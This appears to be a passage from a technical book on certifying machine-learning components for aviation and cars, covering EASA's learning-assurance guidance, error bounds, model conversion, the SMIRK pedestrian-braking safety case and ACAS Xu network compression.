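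The process starts with requirements for the constituent, covering safety, security, function, interfaces and the operational design domain. Developers also write requirements for data quality, such as the accuracy and origin of the data, the quality of the labels and the independence of the data sets. Later steps often create requirements that can't be traced to a higher-level one. For example, a developer may choose a network that accepts only square images, so the cropping program must now produce them. EASA calls these derived requirements and wants developers to report them to the engineers doing the safety assessment.

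In the next step, data management, developers collect, label and prepare the data, then divide them into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model on the training set, compare candidate models on the validation set, and keep the test set for verification.

The developers also have to check that the data are complete. One method is to divide the operational design domain into cells and count the examples in each. If the landing aid's domain has ten bands of distance, ten of altitude, four times of day, five grades of visibility and three runway surfaces, there are 6,000 cells. At 100 images per cell, the developers need 600,000. The count does not cover everything that can appear in the background, so EASA expects expert judgement as well.

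Data are representative if their distribution matches the one found in operation. A set with 100 images in every cell may be complete, but it is not representative if nine landings in ten are in good visibility. An overall error rate measured on that set would give fog far more weight than it has in operation. Developers can use standard statistical tests to compare the distributions of simple properties such as altitude or brightness, but comparing whole images requires more elaborate methods.

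In learning process management, developers decide how they will train the model and what results they will accept. They specify the architecture, the learning algorithm, the loss function, the method of setting the starting parameters and the training hardware and software. If they want the training environment to count as evidence, they have to qualify it, that is, show that it is reliable enough. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the preferred approach is to rely on the environment as little as possible and concentrate on the inference model.

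During model training, developers then alternate between fitting parameters and comparing results on the validation set. Next, in learning process verification, they evaluate the trained model on the test set. If the results are poor, they may improve the data or the training settings. EASA warns that this can invalidate the test set and that the developers may need to collect a new one.

In the remaining steps, developers turn the trained model into an inference model, verify it and integrate it with the rest of the aircraft system. They also check that the earlier verification was complete, which EASA calls "verification of verification". For instance, the tests have to cover all pairs of parameters in the operational design domain. The landing aid has 387 pairs of values, such as "dusk" with "wet runway", and 6,000 full combinations. Covering only the pairs takes far fewer tests, but it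 can miss a fault that appears only at dusk, on a wet runway and in mist. The W ends with conventional verification of the constituent's requirements in the complete system.

### No learning after approval

Issue 02 covers only offline learning, with the model frozen at the time of approval. The applicant must also confirm that the system has no online learning capability, and EASA does not currently accept applications for systems that have one. Switching the capability off in a setting therefore doesn't appear to be enough. The restriction follows from the structure of the W-shaped process, because all the later steps collect evidence about one particular model.

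A company can still replace a frozen model. EASA expects it to keep strict version control, release only tested and approved models, and check recorded data for signs that operating conditions have changed. The data sets and tools used to create the model also come under configuration control, so that an investigator can establish which data it was trained on.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly distinguishes "learned" from "learning" AI, and is starting with models that do not change after deployment. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early project, Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient altitudes to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins classified the function at level D because the pilot makes the decision. It gave the FAA separate descriptions of the network and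 its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed in writing on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

### Stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model

EASA uses "stability" for two properties. One, covered by Objective LM-11, is a property of the learning algorithm. Developers examine how much the trained model changes if they replace some training images, introduce labelling errors or start from different random parameters. For the data changes, they compare A(D) with A(D′), where D′ is the slightly altered training set.

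Objective LM-12 concerns a trained model that is already fixed. Developers compare its output f(x) with f(x′), where x′ is a slightly changed input, for example because of sensor noise, to see how much the output changes. They have to do this across the whole operational design domain, including its extreme conditions.

A model can satisfy either LM-11 or LM-12 and fail the other. A training program that ignored its data and always returned the same network would be perfectly stable under LM-11, but that network might stop detecting the runway whenever one pixel changed. Conversely, suppose developers train the landing aid's network ten times with different starting parameters. Each network is wrong on about 2% of the test images, but on images of wet runways at dusk their error rates range from 3% to 15%. The network with the 3% error rate may respond smoothly to sensor noise everywhere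 and satisfy LM-12, even though the learning algorithm is clearly unstable in these conditions.

Only one of the ten networks will fly, but the other nine are still worth studying because engineers can test the chosen network on only a sample of possible inputs. The spread from 3% to 15% suggests that the training data do little to determine the behaviour at dusk. The chosen network may have done well partly by luck, especially if the developers chose it for its score on those images. The next version might also be much worse at dusk after training on almost the same data. Evidence about the learning algorithm is therefore relevant to a frozen model, though it can't replace tests of that model.

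### Two bounds on the error rate

Under objective LM-04, a company has to provide a numerical generalisation bound. This is a limit on how much worse the model may perform on new data than it did during development. EASA gives an example from statistical learning theory that applies to the training error, the share of the training examples that the model gets wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the true error rate and the training error is less than

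√[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

Here N is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails. The number d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures the complexity of the whole family of models from which training selects one. For a family that sorts inputs into two classes, d is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible way.

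If d = 10,000, N = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.01, then ln(2N/d) = ln 200, or about 5.3, so the numerator is about 53,000. Dividing by a million and taking the square root gives 0.23. A model with a training error of 1% could therefore have a true error rate of almost 24% without violating the bound.

Testing gives a much tighter limit. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that is fixed before anyone sees the test results. The probability that its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²), where n is the number of independent test cases. This bound does not depend on the model's complexity. Setting it equal to δ gives ε = √[ln(1/δ) / (2n)]. With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.01, ε is about 1.5 percentage points.

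| Measured error | VC dimension d | Number of examples | Allowed gap at δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training error | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 23 points |
| Training error | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 83 points |
| Training error | 10,000 | 500,000,000 | 1.5 points |
| Test error | any | 10,000 | 1.5 points |

The difference comes from selection. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a fair coin ten times. There is about a 62% chance that at least one of them gets ten heads. If that person tosses the coin ten more times, the expected number of heads is still five. The training error is like the first ten tosses, because the parameters were chosen for their good results on the training examples, and the test error is like the next ten.

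A bound on the training error must cover every model the program could have selected. The term d ln(2N/d) is roughly the logarithm of the number of ways the family can label the training data, so a more flexible family gets a wider bound. A test concerns only the model that training produced. If the developers fixed that model before the test, it doesn't matter how many others they could have chosen.

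EASA recognises that the VC bound is often too high to be useful for large models such as neural networks, unless the developers have an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it therefore suggests using bounds from the testing phase, which require a large test set in addition to the training data.

The 1.5-point gap depends on the test cases being independent. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 10,000 images in less than six minutes, perhaps during one approach to one runway. These images share the same light and background, so they provide much less information than 10,000 images from different landings. Repeated use of the test set also weakens the result. If developers fix 100 candidate models in advance and pick the one that does best on the test set, they can correct for this by replacing δ with δ/100, which widens the gap to 2.1 points. If they keep adjusting models in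 response to the test results, no correction this simple is available.

Even 1.5 points may be far too coarse for a safety requirement. If the landing aid may report a false position in at most one image in 100,000, the developers would need about 460,000 independent test cases without an error to demonstrate this at 99% confidence. They could instead specify how errors may be spread over time, or have another part of the system catch the errors.

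EASA describes the gap as the difference between development and operation, but the mathematics assumes that the data in both come from the same distribution. In the earlier identity, the Hoeffding bound limits only the test-sampling error, R_design(f) − R_test(f), and does not cover conversion from f to g or distribution shift. EASA has separate objectives for conversion and also expects requirements for detecting inputs outside the intended distribution.

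### From the trained model to the aircraft's computer

Freezing is one of the first technical steps after training. The training software stores information the aircraft does not need, such as the gradients, which indicate how to adjust each parameter to reduce the loss. Engineers remove this information and turn the parameters from variables into constants. They may then convert the model to another file format, because the aircraft uses different software. Freezing a model at approval also requires control over who may replace the resulting file.

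Objective IMP-04 requires developers to identify every transformation after training, along with the tools and hardware that carry it out, and to check how the transformation affects the model's behaviour and performance. A format conversion should leave the behaviour unchanged, but optimisation may change it. EASA mentions Winograd algorithms, which reduce the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer. One such algorithm computes two neighbouring outputs of a filter with three weights using four multiplications instead of six. The results are the same in exact arithmetic but can differ slightly when a computer rounds intermediate values.

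Pruning and quantisation can have larger effects. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour, EASA requires developers to return to the learning part of the W, assess the optimisation and verify the changed model. However, EASA also permits some optimisations during implementation, including the choice of arithmetic, such as fixed-point numbers. Tolerances reduce the apparent conflict between these rules. Developers set them in advance for the difference between the outputs of the trained and inference models, and a change within the tolerances can stay in implementation.

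Showing that the difference is always within the tolerances can be difficult. If eight bits represent weights between −1 and 1, the steps are about 0.0078 wide, so rounding changes a weight by at most about 0.0039. Suppose a neuron multiplies 1,000 inputs, each of size 1, by their weights and adds the results. In the worst case, every rounding error is as large as possible and shifts the sum in the same direction, which changes it by about 3.9. If the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, a typical change is only about 0.07. Tests on ordinary images will usually show a change close to the typical one, but a claim about all inputs has to cover the worst case.

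Objective IMP-06 therefore requires more than a repeat of the accuracy test. Developers first list the properties that the transformations must preserve, then verify that the transformations have made none of them worse. EASA expects developers to need special techniques such as formal methods, which use mathematical proof (see the chapter on collision-avoidance networks). A comparison of error rates could miss important changes. Suppose f and g each get 200 of 10,000 test images wrong, but have only 150 of these errors in common. Both have an error rate of 2.0%, yet conversion has corrected 50 answers and made 50 others wrong. If the new errors all occur on short runways, the pilot may be worse off with g. Comparing the answers image by image would reveal these errors.

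The hardware and software that run the model can also affect its results. Different mathematical libraries may round differently, for example. Objective IMP-07 requires developers to identify the differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the inference model, and to assess whether those differences affect the results. The objective does not apply if developers fully verify the model's properties on the target platform, the computer that will run it on the aircraft.

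Further EASA objectives require applicants to measure the inference model's performance on the test set and to recheck its stability and robustness, even though the trained model passed similar checks. Applicants then test the machine-learning constituent on the target platform, and again inside its subsystem with representative connections to the sensors. EASA notes that additional guidance is needed for graphics processors, which many neural networks use, because their tasks can interfere with each other in complex ways and their timing can vary.

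These checks apply to the inference model and its platform, and they can find faults that testing in the training software cannot reveal. Cima and colleagues call it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the move from the development environment to the operational one. The later chapter on Claude gives an example of faults in the software that serves a trained model.

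### ED-324/ARP6983: the deployed model as software

EASA's objectives describe what a company should demonstrate, but many of the detailed methods are to come from industry standards. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, a European organisation for aviation equipment standards, has been working on one such standard since 2019. EUROCAE numbers it ED-324 and SAE numbers it ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA that August, summarises the seventh draft.

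The draft standard covers only non-adaptive models that learn from labelled data before deployment. For airborne systems it goes up to assurance level C, the same limit as in EASA's Issue 02. For ground systems it allows software assurance level 2 and, on a separate scale, assurance level 3, each one level higher than Issue 02 allows. A company could therefore follow the standard for an air traffic control tool that EASA would not yet accept.

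In the standard, an ML constituent may contain several hardware and software items, as in EASA's scheme, or form part of a single item. The second option is useful when a small network is embedded in a larger program.

According to the presentation, a deployed model is software, and it is either correct and qualified, possibly with known problems on record, or incorrect and not qualified. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation authorities, EASA (2026) appears to take the opposite view: "the behaviour of the model cannot be separated from the data and learning process".

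The SAE and EUROCAE view correctly describes how a frozen model runs. If two companies used different data and happened to produce identical inference models, both models would produce the same outputs from the same inputs on the same computer. The model does not use its training data when it processes a camera image, and the later discovery of a mistake in its training records does not by itself make it less reliable.

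Such a mistake does change what engineers can reasonably believe about the model. Learning that every test image of a wet runway also appeared in the training set would not change the landing aid's outputs, but it would greatly weaken the evidence for its performance on wet runways. EASA makes its statement under the heading of assurance and data management, so it is best read as a claim about evidence. On that reading, the two positions are compatible. SAE and EUROCAE also centre their process on learning assurance and set requirements for data quality.

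The word "correct" remains difficult to apply to a trained model. A conventional program that sorts a list is wrong if it misplaces one entry, but a runway detector that misses 2% of images may meet its specification. The presentation addresses this by equating safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds and accepting some errors. This works only if the thresholds measure what matters for safety, because two models with the same error rate can present very different dangers, as in the robot arm example.

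Calling the model "software" could also mislead engineers into treating an update as a small local repair. As with the robot arm, retraining to correct one fault can change the model's outputs for other inputs.

The treatment of sensors raises a similar concern. SAE and EUROCAE treat failures of the supporting hardware, including sensors and graphics processors, as random. That suits a camera that wears out. It may not suit a new type of camera that takes slightly darker pictures, like the factory's replacement sensor, because any resulting failures would be systematic. EASA's approach covers this case more clearly because brightness and contrast can be part of the constituent's operational design domain, so engineers would have to check whether the new pictures still fall within the approved range.

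### Status in autumn 2026

In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, but it missed that date. EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, the working group's page, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Documents with supporting information and use cases are due in June 2027, along with a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

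EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from labelled or unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI later.

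Public comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses when AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* appeared. The NPA is therefore still a proposal. It sets out a general framework, which a second proposal is to apply to the rules for individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026. EASA's September conference paper does not include it in its list of recent publications.

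EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June and invited comments until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicitly stated knowledge) and Level 3 systems, which can operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. According to mefby's blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), which summarises the opening chapters, EASA keeps the W but extends it beyond data to the scenarios and stored knowledge that newer kinds of system use. EASA also proposes to lower the required assurance level by one step, within firm limits, for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall.

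EASA's Issue 02 explicitly excludes online learning. The announcement of Proposed Issue 03 lists reinforcement learning among the new techniques but does not mention online learning, and the September conference paper does not announce a change of policy on it. Adding reinforcement learning does not mean that EASA now accepts learning in flight, because developers can freeze an agent after training it in a simulator, as in the emergency brake example. A company that wants an aircraft system to keep learning after approval cannot use the announcement or the paper as evidence that EASA will allow it.

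## A pedestrian detector: safety requirements placed on the data

EASA wants applicants to set requirements for their data and show that the data meet them, but it leaves the details to them. A Swedish group of researchers and engineering companies worked out such details for a car. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, together with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Anyone can download the software, the 185 gigabytes of data and the safety argument, and compare them.

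SMIRK's radar detects an object ahead and calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around any pedestrian. A second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data, and a few rules check that the result is physically plausible. If the detection passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

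### The six stages of AMLAS

The safety case follows AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York described in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021).

| Stage | Work | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Find out how the component could contribute to a hazard of the whole system | Safety requirements for the component, in terms that do not depend on machine learning |
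| 2. Requirements | Translate these into measurable performance and robustness | Machine-learning safety requirements, for stages 3 to 5 |
| 3. Data management | Specify, collect, label and check the data | Development data, internal test data and verification data |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and compare them on the internal test data | The chosen model and a log of the decisions behind it |
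| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data that its developers have not seen | Independent test results |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test the whole | Integration results and a log of known errors |

In the notation used earlier, stage 3 produces D, stage 4 applies A to obtain f, and stage 5 tests f. Stage 6 covers the inference model and the runtime data path together, so AMLAS, like TR 5469, has no separate stage for conversion. Each stage ends with its own written argument, and a poor result may require the developers to return to any earlier stage. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that AMLAS is mainly for models that learn offline from labelled data, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models.

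SMIRK's developers combined AMLAS with ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise when a system perceives or performs too poorly even though nothing has malfunctioned. They also expected ISO 8800, a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, but it came out as ISO/PAS 8800 in 2024, two years after their paper, so the SMIRK case does not show compliance with it.

### From a hazard to a test result

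The hazard analysis found two ways in which SMIRK could cause harm. It could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. The path from the missed pedestrian to a test result has six steps:

1. The hazard is that SMIRK does not brake for a pedestrian in the car's path.
2. The system must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.
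3. The detector must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the time to collision falls below four seconds.
4. The detector may miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 metres.
5. The data must include every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain.
6. On the verification data, the complete detector misses pedestrians in 2,927 of 92,592 images within 50 metres, or 3.2%.

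The weakest link is between steps 3 and 4, where "all" becomes 93%. Borg and colleagues took the 93% in a related accuracy requirement from an example in AMLAS, and an earlier study inspired the 7% limit. They checked in simulation that SMIRK works with the accuracy figure, but derived neither number from an acceptable risk of injury. An assessor can therefore trace the 3.2% back to the hazard and still not know whether 7% would be safe enough.

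Step 5 also depends on a judgement about which types of pedestrian exist. The developers chose eight from the simulator's catalogue of figures: three women and three men in various styles of dress, a male road worker and a boy. A manufacturer of a real car would have to consult traffic observations and accident records instead, and could never be sure that its list was complete.

### Four properties of the data

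AMLAS groups data requirements under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.

Data are relevant if they match the conditions and equipment of the intended use. For example, SMIRK requires pictures taken from a camera position like the one on the car. If developers reused pictures from a camera on a lorry's roof, the network would learn how pedestrians look from above and might miss them when the camera is lower, on a car.

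Completeness means that the data cover the whole range of conditions. SMIRK's data do not fully meet one of its own requirements, which is to include pedestrians moving at anything from a standstill to 15 km/h. The scripts that generated the images move every pedestrian at a constant 1, 2, 3 or 4 metres per second, so nobody stands still. Borg and colleagues consider the requirement met because the boxes vary in shape, which indicates walking and running but does not show that anyone stood still. They also mention that stationary pedestrians are difficult for some detection systems. SMIRK did brake for all three stationary pedestrians in the main set of system tests, which is reassuring but does not make the data complete.

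Accuracy concerns how well the data, including the labels, reflect the truth. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first chose labels by majority vote and later settled their disagreements by adjudication. With the new labels, the same model made 30% fewer errors. A simulator avoids most labelling mistakes because it knows which pixels belong to the pedestrian, but it can still produce a misleading label. In one SMIRK image, little more than an arm is visible. A single stray pixel, probably part of the same pedestrian, made the labelled box much larger, and the scoring then counted the network's sensible box around the arm as an error. (ISO 21448 excludes deliberate attacks, so poisoned data are left to the chapter on collision-avoidance networks.)

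Balance is about how often each kind of case appears in the data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model from the AI company DeepMind for detecting acute kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6% of its training data, although hospitals would use it for women too. Because the data included some women, a check only for missing groups would not have caught the imbalance.

### How an average can hide a group

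Suppose a test set contains 950 adults and 50 children, and a detector finds 945 of the adults and 35 of the children. The detection rate is 99.5% for adults but only 70% for children. The detector would still meet an overall requirement of 93%, because it found 980 of the 1,000 pedestrians, or 98%.

The overall rate is the average weighted by group size: 0.95 × 99.5% + 0.05 × 70% = 98%. In a test set with equal numbers of adults and children, the same detector would score about 85%. Both results are correct. If one pedestrian in twenty is a child, 98% is the best estimate of how often the detector finds a randomly chosen pedestrian, but it is a poor guide to the danger outside a school.

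Developers can fix this by setting a limit for each group that matters and testing enough members of each. With 50 children, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so the true rate for children could easily be 60% or 80%. With 1,000 children, the standard error would be about 1.4 points. If developers also need an overall rate, they can weight each group's result by its real proportion.

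### The data behind SMIRK's detector

For each of the eight figures, scripts ran 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Borg and colleagues then divided the data by figure. The development data contain two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, plus cylinders as examples of other objects. The internal test data contain another man and woman, plus spheres and cones. The verification data contain a businesswoman, the child and the road worker, plus cubes and pyramids.

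This division makes the tests more demanding. Images of the same figure on the same road are very similar, so a network tested on figures from its training data could do well just by recognising them. But the division also means that the network was trained on only three adults, with no children or road workers. Under AMLAS, all three data sets should meet the data requirements, which for SMIRK include covering every type of pedestrian. The eight figures together cover every type, but no single data set does. With so few figures, the developers could not both train the network on every type of pedestrian and test it on unfamiliar figures.

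The detector is YOLOv5s, a standard network for finding objects in images, with about 7.5 million parameters. It gives each box it draws a confidence score, and SMIRK ignores boxes that score below 0.448. The developers chose this threshold so that no more than one false box would remain per thousand images, measured on images held back from the development data. Engineers from a company not involved in developing the model then tested it on the verification data.

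| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False boxes per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

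The detector alone draws twice as many false boxes as the requirement allows. In the images used to set the threshold, the only objects other than pedestrians were cylinders, and about half of the false boxes on the verification data involve pyramids. Most of the rest are poorly fitting boxes around the child. The scoring counts a box as false if the area it shares with the labelled box is less than half of the area the two cover together, even if it contains a pedestrian. Many of the boxes counted as false would therefore lead SMIRK to brake correctly.

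### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

To reduce false alarms, SMIRK uses an autoencoder for out-of-distribution detection, which means identifying inputs unlike the data used in development. The autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the image from them. Its developers trained it on the development data, so it should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. If the average squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and does not brake for it.

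The autoencoder examines only the area around the detected object. An earlier version examined the whole image and looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but it could not detect a cone on the road. The final version is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it for objects less than 10 metres away.

On the verification data, the check reduces the false boxes within 80 metres from 330 to 23 and rejects every cube and pyramid. It also raises the number of missed pedestrians at that range from 210 to 2,972. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but they tested one of them against a looser limit than they had written. The written requirement allows repeated misses in at most 1% of image sequences, and they tested against 3%. With the check, the result is 2.3%, so the detector fails the requirement as written. Without the check, it fails the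 requirement on false boxes.

The published results for separate groups also show which pedestrians the check rejects. It causes 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres. The road worker, the only man in the verification data, accounts for 2,546 of them, the child for 203 and the businesswoman for 13. Each of these pedestrians appears in about 30,700 images at this range, so SMIRK misses the road worker in roughly 8% of them, which is above the 7% limit. This is not visible in the 3.2% average, just as the children were not visible in the 98% in the invented example. Borg and colleagues looked most closely at the child, whom they considered the most troublesome case, and found a miss rate of only 0.81%.

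The most likely explanation is that the autoencoder's training data included no one in work clothes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) offers a useful way to classify such cases. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the operational design domain of a car built for Europe, so rejecting it is correct. A rare European sign with only a few training images is a gap in the data. If the images were adequate but the training settings kept the network from learning the sign, the gap is in the model. The road worker belongs inside SMIRK's operational design domain, so rejecting him points to a gap in the data. A check that measures only resemblance to the training data cannot distinguish him from a pyramid, which should be rejected.

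Once SMIRK has rejected an object as unfamiliar, it keeps that classification whatever later images show, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can prevent it from braking for that person at all. The developers accept extra misses because the driver can still brake for a pedestrian but can do almost nothing about sudden ghost braking. That is a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance system, but a driverless car would need a different response to unfamiliar inputs, such as slowing down.

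Tests of the complete system gave better results. The developers selected 25 scenarios from 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction. Together, the 25 include every pair of values. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all of them, including four with the road worker, and never braked for the simple shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios that began with them only 15 or 20 metres apart. Better detection would not have helped, as with the robot arm that cannot stop in time. Both scenarios count as passes because the test required SMIRK to start braking, not to avoid a collision.

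### Training and testing in the same simulator

All of SMIRK's images come from one simulator. This is consistent with its stated purpose, since SMIRK only has to work in that simulator. It becomes a problem if someone uses the results as evidence about a real car.

Suppose the simulator draws an unusually sharp shadow under every pedestrian. A network could learn to detect the shadow instead of the person. It would do well on the verification data, which have the same shadows, but miss people on an overcast day. More images from the same simulator would not reveal the fault. In the earlier identity, differences between the simulated and the real road belong to the distribution-shift bracket, which simulated tests cannot measure.

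The number of images also makes the results look more precise than they are. For 208,884 independent images, Hoeffding's inequality would allow a gap of only about 0.3 percentage points, but these images, like the landing aid's camera frames, are not independent. They show only three people, so for a claim about pedestrians in general, the effective sample size is closer to three.

False alarms are even harder to judge. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scene barely varies, and nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there. Only about 2% of the development images have no pedestrian, and most of those show an empty road. Real roads have signposts, bins and tree trunks, so we can infer little from SMIRK's very low rate of false boxes about ghost braking outside the simulator. The radar is also simplified, with all pedestrians returning the same signal and all other shapes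 returning the signal of a sphere.

Simulation remains useful for scenes too dangerous to stage, such as a child running in front of a fast car. Under AMLAS, developers may use it but should identify the differences between simulation and reality and show that they do not matter for safety. Borg and colleagues recommend running SMIRK in other simulators and comparing the results with controlled physical tests. In their earlier work, two simulators sometimes produced considerably different results for very similar scenarios. Even a modest set of real photographs kept out of training would probably be more informative than another hundred thousand simulated images.

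### Why good data are not enough

Even if the data have all four properties, the model may still be poor. The developers might stop training too early, choose an unsuitable network or let it memorise details of the training images that do not recur elsewhere. Performance also depends on SMIRK's confidence threshold. Raising it would reduce the false boxes and increase the misses, even with the same data and parameters.

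Hawkins and colleagues accept this objection. In AMLAS, the argument about data supports only the claim that the data are good enough to make a satisfactory model possible. A separate argument about learning covers the choice of model and settings and the results on the internal test data. A third argument, about verification, relies on tests that the developers could not prepare for. The team that collects the verification data should look for realistic cases that make the model fail and keep them from the developers, who might otherwise fix those cases without fixing the general weakness.

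The data need their own safety argument even if the model passes verification, because the verification data come from the same stage as the training data and follow the same requirements. If nobody thinks of wheelchair users, they will be missing from both sets, and the model will pass without being tested on them.

All these arguments also depend on the stage 1 assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct. SMIRK's requirements cover only upright pedestrians, so the arguments don't cover a person lying on the road, however good the data, training and tests are.

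### Updating the evidence from use

Once a car is on the road, its manufacturer can compare the detector's performance with the original test results. It can collect evidence safely by running the detector in shadow mode, like the sepsis model in the Dutch hospital. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes a method for updating the evidence about each component in this way. The method changes the estimate of the component's reliability but not the model's parameters, so it is compatible with a frozen model.

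CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations, such as clear weather by day or fog at dawn or dusk, and keeps a separate count of successes r and failures s for each. With the settings that Herd and colleagues use, the estimated probability of success is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The extra 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption of 50%, which loses influence as evidence accumulates. A separate measure of uncertainty, 2 / (r + s + 2), also shrinks. If it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method divides the evidence between the possibilities. With an 80% chance of rain, for example, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather.

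Herd and colleagues tried this on a newer version of the YOLO detector and BDD100K, a public collection of labelled driving images. Overall, the detector found 65.3% of the people.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
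| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall figure doesn't show the poor result in fog, and it looks very certain because the sample is large. Herd and colleagues put the foggy situation among those where performance seems adequate but needs more testing, which is too generous. Even with so few people, finding only 5 of 22 is strong evidence that the detector does much worse in fog than in clear daylight, unless the misses were closely related, for instance because they came from a few images of the same crowd. A manufacturer should exclude such conditions from the operational design domain until it has better results.

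The study used existing labelled images and a synthetic test, not data from cars in use, so it avoided the major practical difficulty of finding the detector's failures without labels. The labels in BDD100K show which people the detector missed, but a car in shadow mode has no such labels and may record nothing unusual when the detector overlooks someone. To count these failures, the manufacturer needs another sensor, a better detector run later on the recordings, or people to label a sample, and each of these can also make mistakes.

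The method also treats all misses in a situation alike, so overlooking a distant, half-hidden person counts as much as overlooking someone directly in front of the car. Dividing the situations more finely would help, but would soon leave too little data in each. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 situations. Herd and colleagues also point out that old observations never lose weight, so the estimate adjusts slowly if performance changes. Counts from before a retraining describe the old model.

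## Collision-avoidance networks: how far checks on the trained model can go

The test results for SMIRK's pedestrian detector all come from samples, so they don't establish what the network will do with a new image. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, including untested ones. If engineers could prove enough about a frozen model, perhaps they could ignore how it was trained. The most favourable case for this idea is a set of small neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions.

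### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong turn by 3 degrees a second. The advisories come from a table of scores. To build it, the designers modelled encounters between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and another aircraft (the intruder), then used dynamic programming, an optimisation method, to score every advisory in every situation.

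Seven quantities define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table covers 120 million situations even after the designers thinned it out by a factor of 180. With five scores for each situation, the table takes more than 2 gigabytes. It would have to shrink to less than about 120 megabytes to run on older certified aircraft computers.

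Julian and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of nine vertical-separation times and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as input, and together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

The training method greatly affected how closely the networks matched the table. With a standard loss function, an early network reproduced the table's turning advisories only 72–74% of the time, because the best two scores are often close together and a small error can reverse their order. A loss function that penalized such errors more heavily raised this to 90–94%. In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of 45 small networks had about 25% more near mid-air collisions than the table. After two changes to the training, the rate was about the same as the table's.

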